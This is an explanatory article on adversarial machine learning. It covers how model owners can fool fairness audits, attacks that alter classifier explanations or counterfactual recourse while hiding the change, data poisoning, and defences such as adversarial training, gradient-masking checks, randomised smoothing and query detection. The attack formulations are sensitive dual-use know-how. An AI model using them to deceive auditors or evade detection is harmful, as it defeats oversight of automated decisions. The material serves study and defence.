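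A gap in outcomes between groups does not by itself show what caused it. The groups may differ in income or past defaults, which a lender may be entitled to consider. Equal rates don't prove equal treatment either. In an example from Popoola and Sheppard, two applicants who differ only in their group both get a loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. Popoola and Sheppard recommend testing outcomes first and then examining the explanations, since neither check replaces the other.

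An owner who knows which records belong to the audit can also cheat on an outcome test. To reduce a gap |d| to a tolerated level ε, the owner must change at least (|d| − ε)·n answers, where n is the number of records from the smaller group. In an audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups, the owner would have to change two answers to hide a gap that exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. Hiding the COMPAS model's complete discrimination, a gap of 1, would require changing 180 answers with a tolerance of 0.1.

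Godinot and colleagues cite a case of such behaviour. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up, instead of screening all advertisers.

An auditor can check for changed answers by including some records for which it already knows the model's true answers, for example from queries it sent earlier as an ordinary customer. If 20 of 400 records are known in this way, and the provider recognises none of them and changes two answers, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of detecting a change. Godinot and colleagues therefore make the provider classify a much larger set of records, and the auditor uses a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval to fetch the answers it wants without revealing which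 ones. They prove that the provider must then falsify substantially more answers to hide the same gap, which makes detection more likely. The provider still knows that the whole set belongs to an audit and could answer all of it with a fairer model, so the auditor still needs the records with known answers.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes another check for when the auditor has no such answers. The auditor collects its own labelled examples and becomes suspicious if the model gets too many of them wrong. Making an unfair model look fair usually means changing correct answers as well as wrong ones, which raises the error rate. The examples must stay private, because a platform that knows them can choose answers that look both fair and accurate enough whenever such answers exist.

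Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that an honest platform would pass this accuracy test. The test requires reliable labels, which don't exist for refused applicants in lending.

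## How can a small change to an input alter its explanation?

The scaffolding attack changes the model rather than people's records. An attacker can also alter a record slightly to get a different explanation from the same model. Vadillo and colleagues classify such attacks by whether they change the prediction, the explanation or both.

| Prediction | Explanation | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
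| kept | changed | A refused loan applicant gets the wrong reason and fixes the wrong problem |
| changed | kept | A reviewer finds the explanation normal and misses the wrong prediction |
| changed | changed | The explanation supports the wrong class and makes it more convincing |

Vadillo and colleagues expect a layperson to accept any of these, but they expect an expert to notice a plainly wrong class or reason. The attacker therefore needs ambiguity to fool an expert. For instance, if a photograph shows two objects, the explanation can highlight the less prominent one.

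### Same prediction, different explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the perturbation that changes an explanation most without changing the predicted class or altering any pixel by more than ε. They attacked gradient-based attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the class score. One version of the attack lowers the importance of the top pixels, another shifts the centre of the highlighted area, and a third moves the highlighting to a region the attacker chooses. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the third version moved the highlighting to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

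Some of this fragility appears without an attacker. When random noise was added to 512 ImageNet photographs with ε at 8 brightness levels, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The maps kept their general shape, however, and deliberate attacks changed them far more. Explanations that list the most influential training images were also fragile. For pictures of roses and sunflowers, only about two of the top five training images stayed in the top five after an attack.

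Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the explanation method works correctly in these cases. It measures the network's sensitivity at two different points, and the sensitivity differs between them. To a first approximation, a perturbation δ changes the gradient by H·δ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes change. The original fraud filter has constant slopes of 3 and 4, so H is zero and no perturbation can change its gradient.

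Their simplest vulnerable model is a linear score passed through a curve, like the fraud filter when it converts scores to probabilities. This model is only vulnerable in a limited way. The curve multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 3 to 4 and the ranking never changes. To change the ranking, an attacker needs a model whose gradient changes direction.

The slopes of a neural network's score can change abruptly because many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network's score is made of linear pieces that meet at kinks. Suppose the bank's score is the larger of 3·x1 + 4·x2 − 9 and 5·x1 − 9. A payment at (2, 1.01) lies on the first piece, with a score of 1.04 and slopes of (3, 4). A payment at (2, 0.99) lies on the second, with a score of 1 and slopes of (5, 0). The filter flags both, but the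 change of 0.02 in x2 removes the merchant from the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant.

A kink can lie anywhere, so an input far from the decision boundary can still have a fragile explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues also compared the direction that changes the explanation fastest with the one that changes the prediction fastest. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the two directions were often nearly perpendicular, so an attacker can change either the explanation or the prediction without much effect on the other.

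### Choosing the new explanation

An attacker can also choose the whole attribution map in advance. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered a photograph of a dog so that its map matched that of a cat. In another example, the map spelled out a sentence saying that someone had manipulated it. The attack adjusts the image x′ to minimise

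‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ·‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the attribution map, t the map the attacker wants, g the network's output and γ the weight on keeping that output the same. Because ReLU networks have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, the search has no slope to follow. The attack therefore replaces each unit with a smooth approximation, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, which comes closer to ReLU as β grows. It then tests the finished image on the original network.

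Dombrowski and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods. The attacks left every photograph's predicted class unchanged and typically changed the model's output by about 0.001.

They trace the problem to the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. The gradient is always at right angles to this surface, so it turns quickly where the surface bends sharply. If n is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two nearby points p and q on the surface of a smoothed network,

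‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ·D(p, q) ≤ β·C·D(p, q).

Here λ is the surface's greatest curvature in the area, D is the distance measured along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. Two images can be close in a straight line but far apart along a folded surface, so their explanations can be very different.

The bound suggests a defence, which is to compute the explanation on a smoothed copy of the network, with β around 1, and still use the original for predictions. With β = 1, the payments on either side of the kink have slopes of about (3.98, 2.04) and (4.02, 1.96), so the explanation barely changes. In the experiments, smoothing restored the original maps, and the smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate when the attacker targeted them directly. But the smoothed explanations are somewhat less accurate, because the filter's real slopes are (3, 4) on one side and (5, 0) on the other,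 and neither smoothed pair matches them. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) adds that a perfectly stable map can still point to the wrong region.

### An attack that needs only outputs

Both of these attacks need the network's parameters. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs only predictions and explanations. It finds the class with the second-highest predicted probability for the original image, then picks another image that the network assigns to that class with high confidence. In a single step, it blends the features with the highest attributions in that second image faintly into the original.

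The table shows how much the attack changed SHAP-based explanations when the borrowed features had a weight of 3%, compared with random noise. The change is the total difference between the original and altered explanations as a share of the original, so it can exceed 100%.

| Share of positive features borrowed | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | Vision transformer, attack | Vision transformer, noise |
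|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 5% | 27.2% | 29.1% | 54.2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 71.9% | 31.5% |
| 40% | 59.9% | 48.8% | 105.8% | 52.1% |

On the vision transformer, a newer type of network, the attack was about twice as effective as noise. On ResNet-18, noise did slightly better when the attack borrowed few features, which is when the change is hardest to see. For this explanation method, Pesce and colleagues' claim that their attack clearly outperforms noise holds only for the transformer and for larger changes to ResNet-18's inputs. The attacker also can't control what the new explanation highlights, and the service would have to return a number for every colour value, as in the XSub attack.

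### Different prediction, same explanation

An ordinary adversarial example often has a strange attribution map, so some researchers proposed using explanations to detect attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, showed that an attacker with white-box access can avoid this. Their attack, ADV², minimises

(prediction loss for the wrong class) + λ·(difference from the wanted map)

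within a limit on the perturbation. The attacker can set the wanted map to that of the unaltered image, so that nothing looks wrong.

In tests with two ImageNet networks and four explanation methods, 96% to 100% of attacks made the network predict the wrong class the attacker had chosen. The highlighted areas before and after the attack had an average overlap of more than 0.5 for every method, and more than 0.9 for one. At an overlap of 0.5, two areas of equal size share only two-thirds of their pixels, but a reviewer usually has no map of the unaltered image for comparison. The attack also worked on a competition-winning classifier of skin lesions, where the overlap was above 0.62.

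Zhang and colleagues argue that these attacks work because an explanation describes only part of what the network does. An attacker can therefore choose the predicted class and the explanation map almost independently. Attacks rarely carried over from one type of explanation method to another, so a reviewer who checks several types is more likely to notice an attack. An attacker who knows all of those types could add a term for each to the attack's objective, though this would make a suitable input harder to find.

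*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) gives the first proven protection against attacks that preserve the explanation, but only for classifiers that take a majority vote over random subsets of the features. A feature's importance is proportional to the share of votes for the winning class among the subsets that contain that feature.

For example, suppose a filter classifies a ten-word message by taking a vote from each subset of three words, and 40% of the votes are "harmless", whichever words the subset contains. If an attacker changes one word, only the votes from the 30% of subsets that contain it can change. The other subsets still contribute "harmless" votes equal to 28% of the total. To reach a majority, the attacker needs more than 22 additional percentage points, so over 73% of the subsets with the changed word must vote "harmless". At that threshold, the average "harmless" share among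 subsets containing each of the other words is about 47%, so the changed word stands out in the explanation. This protection depends on the attacker changing only a few features, so it doesn't suit attacks that slightly change every pixel in an image.

### Cheaper advice for a favoured group

In a 2021 attack by Slack and colleagues, a lender manipulates counterfactual explanations to give one group easier recourse while an auditor sees equal treatment. The lender trains the model together with a small perturbation δ. It later adds δ to the records of refused applicants from the favoured group before running the explanation software.

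The attack exploits the usual search for a counterfactual, which moves in small steps from the applicant's record. The search can stop at a local minimum, where every small step worsens the balance between distance from the record and chance of approval, even though a better point exists elsewhere.

Suppose a model uses a single number. It approves applicants below 2 or above 11, and the chance of approval is lowest at 10.2. For an applicant at 10, approval becomes more likely as the number falls, so a search for a change that would lead to approval moves down and stops near 2, a change of 8. If the lender first adds δ = 0.5, the search starts at 10.5, moves up and stops near 11, only 1 away from the applicant's real value. The search from 10 missed this nearer threshold because it moved down.

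Real models have many features, and training has to shape the surface so that this happens for most of the favoured group. It has two stages. The first chooses δ and the model's parameters together to minimise

classification loss + average of (p(x + δ) − 1)² + average of d(x, x + δ).

The averages cover refused members of the favoured group. The middle term pushes the altered record towards approval, so adding δ may sometimes be enough to move a record across the boundary, as an adversarial perturbation would. The last term keeps δ small.

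The second stage fixes δ and continues to train the model, minimising

classification loss + Cδ + (Cp − Cf)².

Cp and Cf are the average costs of recourse for the protected and favoured groups when the search starts from their real records. Cδ is the favoured group's cost when the search starts from x + δ, still measured from the real record. The squared term makes the two groups look alike to an auditor, and the Cδ term lowers the cost of the hidden route through x + δ. A further condition keeps Cδ below Cp.

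To minimise these costs, the lender has to know how each parameter affects the point where the search stops. The slope of the search's objective is zero at that point. If a parameter changes slightly, the stopping point must move just enough to bring the slope back to zero, and the objective's second derivatives determine how far it moves. The lender therefore needs the formula that the auditor's method minimises, but not the method's code.

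### What the auditor sees

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on the Communities and Crime data, where the "applicants" are US communities and the favourable outcome is a prediction of low violent crime. The protected group is majority-Black communities. They trained each manipulated model, a neural network, against one of four counterfactual methods: Wachter and colleagues' method, a sparse variant that favours changing few features, one guided by typical approved records ("prototypes"), and DiCE, which offers several alternatives.

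| | Wachter | Sparse Wachter | Prototypes | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for protected group | 35.68 | 54.16 | 22.35 | 49.62 |
| Cost for favoured group | 35.31 | 52.05 | 22.65 | 42.63 |
| Cost for favoured group after δ | 1.76 | 22.59 | 8.50 | 9.57 |
| Reduction | 20.1 times | 2.3 times | 2.6 times | 4.5 times |
| Model's accuracy | 80.9% | 77.9% | 79.2% | 81.1% |

An ordinary model had an accuracy of 81.2%, so the manipulation would be hard to detect from accuracy. With Wachter's method, the changes in δ across all 99 features added up to only 0.8, where 1 is the standard deviation of a single feature.

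When the auditor runs the search on real records, the manipulated model's recourse costs for the two groups are 35.68 and 35.31. The ordinary model's costs were 22.70 and 19.11, a much wider gap, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would prefer the manipulated model. But the manipulated model's costs are higher for both groups, which an auditor could notice by comparing it with a similar model. Adding δ did not lower the cost of recourse in the ordinary model, where the favoured group's cost rose slightly to 21.39, so the lower-cost route in the manipulated model comes from its training and not from δ alone.

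Checking whether the recommendations are realistic would not expose the attack either, because the recommendations found after adding δ were outliers less often than the original ones. A record of the inputs the lender sends to its explanation software might expose it. In one example from a loan dataset, the lender changes a man's age by half a year before searching for recommendations.

The attack was weaker with fewer features. On German Credit, where the search could change only seven features, δ roughly halved the cost with both the sparse method and DiCE. On Adult, which has about 33,000 records, δ reduced DiCE's cost from 18.26 to 8.56. The lender also has to know which method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because regulators often publish their tests, but they leave open whether a model trained against one method would also fool another.

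### Making the search harder to steer

One remedy is to start the search somewhere other than the applicant's record. The table gives results for Wachter's method on Communities and Crime.

| Start of the search | Cost reduction from δ | Accuracy of manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| The record itself | 20.1 times | 80.9% |
| Average of records predicted favourable | 16.9 times | 81.4% |
| Random point | 4.3 times | 80.2% |
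| The record plus random noise | 1.2 times | 75.3% |

Noise nearly removed the advantage. Slack and colleagues measured the lower accuracy, which they describe as a drawback of this defence, on a model trained to manipulate the noisy search. Adding noise to the search cannot change the predictions of an existing model that was not trained to manipulate it. Noise also worked with the sparse and prototype methods, and the manipulated models kept accuracies of 79.9% and 80.2%. The more direct drawback is that the same applicant might get different advice each time.

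Limiting the search to fewer features also helped. As Slack and colleagues reduced the number from 99 towards 59, the manipulation stopped producing recourse that required only small changes, and accuracy changed little. However, searching fewer features gives applicants fewer ways to change a decision. Using a model with a quarter of the parameters also weakened the attack, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

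A search that always finds the nearest crossing would not get stuck in local minima. In the one-number example, it would return 11 whether it started at 10 or 10.5. Slack and colleagues call for methods with this guarantee, which is harder to provide for large neural networks.

### Advice that survives later changes

Much of the later work on "robust" counterfactuals instead studies whether the advice still works if the person follows it imperfectly or the model changes. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) requires the recommended record to keep the desired class after any small error. The method finds the best recommendation for a short list of errors, looks for a new error that would make that recommendation fail, adds the error to the list and repeats.

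For the original fraud filter, an error of 0.1 in the worst direction raises the score by 0.5, so advice that allows for this error must aim for a score of −0.5. The nearest payment to (2, 1) with that score is (1.82, 0.76), at a distance of 0.3 instead of 0.2. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that return a region of safe recommendations instead of one point.

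These methods make the recommendation at the end of the search robust to small errors, but the attack by Slack and colleagues changes the input where the search starts. Nearby and distant recommendations can both be robust, so a lender could still steer one group to nearby recommendations and another to distant ones. Preventing this would require giving similar people recommendations that take similar effort to follow.

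An attacker can also change the model deliberately. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who cannot control training but can add records to the training data. Suppose a model copies the label of the nearest training record, with a refused applicant at 0 and an approved one at 2, so the boundary is at 1. If the attacker adds a refused record at 1, the boundary moves to 1.5, and the change the first applicant needs for approval grows by half. The attacker can target one person, a group or everyone who is refused.

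Lenders also retrain their models for ordinary reasons. Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, train several models and direct the advice towards realistic records on which the models agree. But no method is best for every kind of retraining. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compared six robust methods and two standard ones on the same models and applicants, and found that their ranking depended on how the model changed.

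## Which defences make predictions harder to flip?

A defence can move the decision boundary further from real inputs, or it can make the boundary harder to find. Only moving the boundary stops an attacker with white-box access. Researchers have often believed that a new defence moved the boundary, until a proper attack showed that the defence had only hidden it.

### Training on the worst case

The most dependable defence so far is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues put into its standard form in 2018. It replaces each training input with the most damaging version an attacker could make of it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

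min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, E for the average over the data, and δ for any perturbation within the limit. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on what the attack produces. The worst perturbation depends on the current parameters, so training has to repeat the attack at every step.

In a linear filter, the inner maximum can be calculated directly, without a search. The version of the fraud filter with two clocks has the score 3·x1 + 4·x2 + 50·x3 − 9. If a thief can change each feature by 0.1, the score of the payment at (2, 1, 0) can fall by 0.1 × (3 + 4 + 50) = 5.7, from 1 to −4.7. Ordinary training did not push down the weight of 50, because x3 was zero in every past payment. Adversarial training does, because that weight accounts for 5 of the 5.7. With the weight at zero, the score can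 fall by only 0.7, to 0.3, so the filter still flags the altered payment. Its decisions on past payments stay the same.

Widening the margin usually involves a trade-off. Suppose an honest customer makes a payment at (1.9, 0.75), about 0.27 from the theft at (2, 1). No boundary can give both payments a margin of more than about 0.13, so training with an L2 limit of 0.2 cannot protect both against every change within that limit.

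Adversarial training of a neural network typically approximates the inner maximum with ten steps of projected gradient descent. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, this makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Training their best CIFAR-10 model took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Faster versions of adversarial training use a much shorter attack, but they can collapse suddenly, when the network learns to resist the short attack and loses its resistance to longer ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half its runs. With a safeguard the paper also describes, none of four runs collapsed, and their average robust accuracy was 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with a small network and a limit of 8/255. In the same comparison, only a method that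 needed several times as much compute did better.

### Treating near-boundary inputs differently

TRADES, a variant from 2019, divides a model's errors under attack into two groups. Some inputs are wrong before anyone alters them. Others are right but lie within the attacker's reach of the boundary, like the payment at (2, 1) when the limit is 0.2. The loss has one term for each group:

L(f(x), y) + β·max D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

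The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalises the largest difference, D, that a permitted perturbation can make to the model's output, which pushes the boundary away from the data. Raising β puts more weight on robustness relative to ordinary accuracy.

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives each input its own perturbation limit, equal to its current margin. The method finds the shortest perturbation that flips an input's prediction and reduces the loss at that point, which moves the boundary away from the input. This avoids requiring a margin of 0.2 for two payments that are only 0.27 apart.

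*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, keeps a common limit but gives near-boundary inputs more weight. Its motivation is that networks large enough to fit every ordinary training image still could not fit the adversarial versions after 100 passes through the data. GAIRAT therefore concentrates on the inputs that are easiest to attack. It estimates an input's distance from the boundary by counting how many of K attack steps leave the prediction correct. If that count is κ, the weight is

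w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5·(1 − 2κ/K)))/2.

With λ = 0 and K = 10, an input that survives two attack steps has a weight of 0.9975, one that survives five has 0.5, and one that survives eight has 0.0025, so inputs that seem safe have almost no effect on training.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares such methods using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that two are versions of projected gradient descent, one searches for nearby crossings of the decision boundary, and one, Square Attack, uses no gradients. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of about 8/255 on changes to the input. The numbers in each network's name are its depth and width.

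| Training | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (Madry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| MMA | WideResNet-28-4 | 84.36% | 41.44% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial, stopped early | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Adversarial, extra unlabelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
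| GAIRAT, extra unlabelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.36% | 59.64% |

TRADES beats the original adversarial training by nine points on the same architecture. Rice and colleagues matched TRADES in 2020 with plain adversarial training by stopping before the network overfitted, although they used a larger network. MMA's low score partly reflects its much smaller network. GAIRAT's special weighting seems to add little to its high score, since the same architecture in the row above reached almost the same accuracy with extra images and no such weighting.

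Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retested GAIRAT without the extra images. Its robust accuracy was 53.76% under a standard 20-step attack, but fell to 43.89% when they multiplied the model's raw outputs by ten before computing the attack's loss. Plain adversarial training never fell below about 46% in their comparison. Multiplying the outputs left every prediction the same, as with the fraud filter's formula, but gave the attack a more useful gradient. Running the standard attack for 200 small steps had not exposed the problem.

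These results give little reason to think that special treatment of near-boundary inputs adds much to plain adversarial training. Extra data has helped more.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

GAIRAT's inflated score is a case of gradient masking, which Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, define as a local gradient that doesn't usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that masking only makes the gradient point elsewhere, without moving the decision boundary further from the input as robustness does.

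For example, the bank could round every fraud score up to the next whole number. A score is positive after rounding exactly when it was positive before, so no decision changes and the payment at (2, 1) keeps its margin of 0.2. But the rounded score is flat almost everywhere, so the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool have no useful gradient to follow. A thief can still find the decision boundary by bisection, or ignore the rounding and use the original formula.

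*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three causes of gradient masking, following Athalye and colleagues. An operation such as rounding can make the gradient missing or wrong, random steps can make it vary between runs, and it can become too small or too large to use. Some warning signs are easy to check. Attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one, attacks that use gradients should beat those that don't, and an attack with no limit on how much it changes the image should always succeed, since it can replace the image entirely. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers that read marks on ballots, one unlimited attack left accuracy at 16%, so the researchers concluded that the attack was failing.

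A model can pass a standard battery of attacks and still have masked gradients, so the decisive test is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. Zhang and colleagues show how much difference this can make. The defence they examined classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines answers from several layers of the network. They ran increasingly well-adapted attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 8/255:

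| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Same, ignoring the step that combines the layers | 32.6% |
| Same, averaging over the random noise | 27.5% |
| Same, with more steps and another loss | 11.3% |

None of these techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues also altered the network to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example nearby, and the attack from the defence's original evaluation found one only 60% of the time. Researchers can run this check without knowing how robust the real model is. Attackers make mistakes too. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' own evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times the limit.

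Explanations can also be part of a defence. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a network that recognises types of radio signal. When the system detects an attack, it removes the parts of the signal with negative Shapley values and adjusts the network to work without them. Because the ADV² attack controls a prediction and its attribution map together, it would be worth testing such a defence against an attacker who also manipulates the Shapley values.

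### How robust the best models are

On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench that has survived adaptive attacks is 73.71%, from Bartoldson and colleagues. MeanSparse adds a step to their network that damps small variations in its internal features. It reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the added step lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, an adapted attack lowered MeanSparse from 44.78% to 42.25%, also below the 42.66% of the network it was built on.

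*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. In the table, the CIFAR-10 L2 and ImageNet results come from MeanSparse models tested only with AutoAttack, so an attack adapted to those models might lower them.

| Images | Limit | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of that model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
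| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the most robust model under the L-infinity limit makes about 13 times as many errors as the best ordinary model. Some of that gap comes from older architectures. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss in accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half the matches used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

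Some results outside the leaderboard are higher. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a very large network on a web-scale image collection and beat the previous ImageNet record under the L-infinity limit by 11.4 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports 76.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 91.9% on unaltered images. The method compares each image with typical examples of every class, some of which it computes from other images in the same batch. Its designers acknowledge that this disrupts gradients, so they built an adaptive attack and also tested the method with Square Attack. The underlying network scored 74.1% under the same test. MeanSparse's history is a reason not to count the extra 2.3 points until somebody else has attacked the method.

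All these figures depend on the perturbation limit. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the robust accuracy of a small adversarially trained network fell from 46.95% at a limit of 8/255 to 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however large the network and dataset become. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of them no longer looked like their original class. The benchmark is wrong to count errors on those images as model failures, since an adversarial example has to keep its true class.

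### Proving how far away the boundary is

Robust accuracy shows only that known attacks failed. Randomised smoothing gives a proof instead, for L2 distance. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the field, credits the method to Cohen and colleagues. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the majority class. The noise in each feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If there are two classes and the winning class has probability p, no perturbation shorter than

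R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1. R is the certified radius.

For the payment at (2, 1) with σ = 0.5, the noise changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(3² + 4²) = 2.5. The score starts at 1, so the filter flags a noisy copy unless the noise lowers the score by at least 0.4 standard deviations. That gives p = Φ(0.4) ≈ 0.655 and R = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which equals the true margin. With σ = 0.25, p rises to 0.788 but R is still 0.2, because the certificate measures the input's existing margin and does not increase it.

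In practice, the defender has to estimate p from a sample and allow for sampling error. If 655 of 1,000 noisy copies are flagged, the bank can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 0.61, which certifies a radius of 0.14. With 100,000 copies and the same share flagged, it could certify 0.19. For each decision, the model has to run once per copy.

When the boundary is curved, the majority vote over noisy copies has a different boundary from the original classifier. Suppose a filter flags every payment except those in a strip 0.1 wide. With σ = 0.5, only about 8% of the noisy copies of a payment in the middle of the strip fall inside it, so the vote flags that payment too. Smoothing therefore removes thin pockets of error, but Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial inputs mostly don't lie in isolated pockets. To increase the distance between inputs and the boundary, defenders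 train the network on noisy images. More noise allows a larger certified radius but also makes the classes harder to tell apart.

A certified prediction can still be wrong. If the thief moves the payment a distance of 0.6, across the boundary to (1.64, 0.52), the score is −2. The filter lets it through, and smoothing correctly certifies that the prediction stays the same within a radius of 0.4. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) used the same weakness against a defence that checked only a small ball around each input. Its adversarial examples stay misclassified throughout the ball. A certificate protects the prediction for a customer's record against later changes within the certified radius, but a bank that receives only the altered record can't tell what the original was.

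The strength of a guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each one by up to 8/255 can move the image an L2 distance of 1.74. A certified L2 radius of 0.5 covers every such change only up to about 2.3/255 per value. Other methods calculate bounds for L-infinity directly, and RobustBench lists one network trained this way. It is provably correct on 32.24% of images at 8/255, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so at most 0.4% of images are robust but not proven to be. However, its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%.

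### Detecting a search

An attacker with label-only access has to send many queries, which the provider can try to detect. Blacklight, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, stores a compact fingerprint of each image it receives and rejects new images whose fingerprints match too many earlier ones. It works across accounts, so opening a new one doesn't help. In the original tests, it detected all eight attacks tried, often after a handful of queries.

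In 2023 Feng and colleagues adapted existing attacks to evade detectors that look for similar queries, including Blacklight. On several datasets, this raised the success rate from almost zero to almost 100% within a practical number of queries. Published attacks tend to send similar queries, but an attacker who knows what the provider measures can make the queries less similar.

Some attacks don't produce a series of queries to detect. An attacker who works out the perturbation on a surrogate model may need to send only the finished input, and one who receives a counterfactual explanation already has an input on the other side of the decision boundary. DPAttack needed an average of 19 queries to fool Google's image service, which gives a detector few queries in which to spot the attack.

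Payments are also harder to monitor than photographs, because millions of customers make nearly identical payments every day, while two nearly identical photographs from strangers are suspicious. The thief's bisection tests payments at (1.5, 1), (1.75, 1) and (1.625, 1), but someone buying lunch three days in a row could produce the same records. A bank would have to combine similarity with other signs, such as several payments on one card within an hour.

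Randomising the answers makes each query less informative. If the bank gave the wrong answer to one query in ten, a bisection search could easily settle on the wrong point. But the bank would also give the wrong answer to one honest customer in ten, and an attacker can average out independent errors by asking more often. Adding randomness only to payments near the boundary would harm fewer customers, but the attacker could recognise the boundary by its inconsistent answers. Rate limits also make a search slower, or force the attacker to use more accounts, without changing the margin. They work best where failed attempts are penalised, as when a bank blocks the card after a few flagged payments.

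### Trees, records and the cost of faking a feature

For tabular data, the defender can sometimes calculate margins exactly. Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box of inputs, such as "x1 above 1.6 and x2 below 1". A record's margin is its distance to the nearest box with a different class, which a computer can find by checking every leaf. Banks more often use ensembles, which add up the scores of hundreds of trees. Kantchelian and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding the nearest input that an ensemble classifies differently is intractable in the worst case, so defenders of large ensembles often calculate a lower bound on the margin instead.

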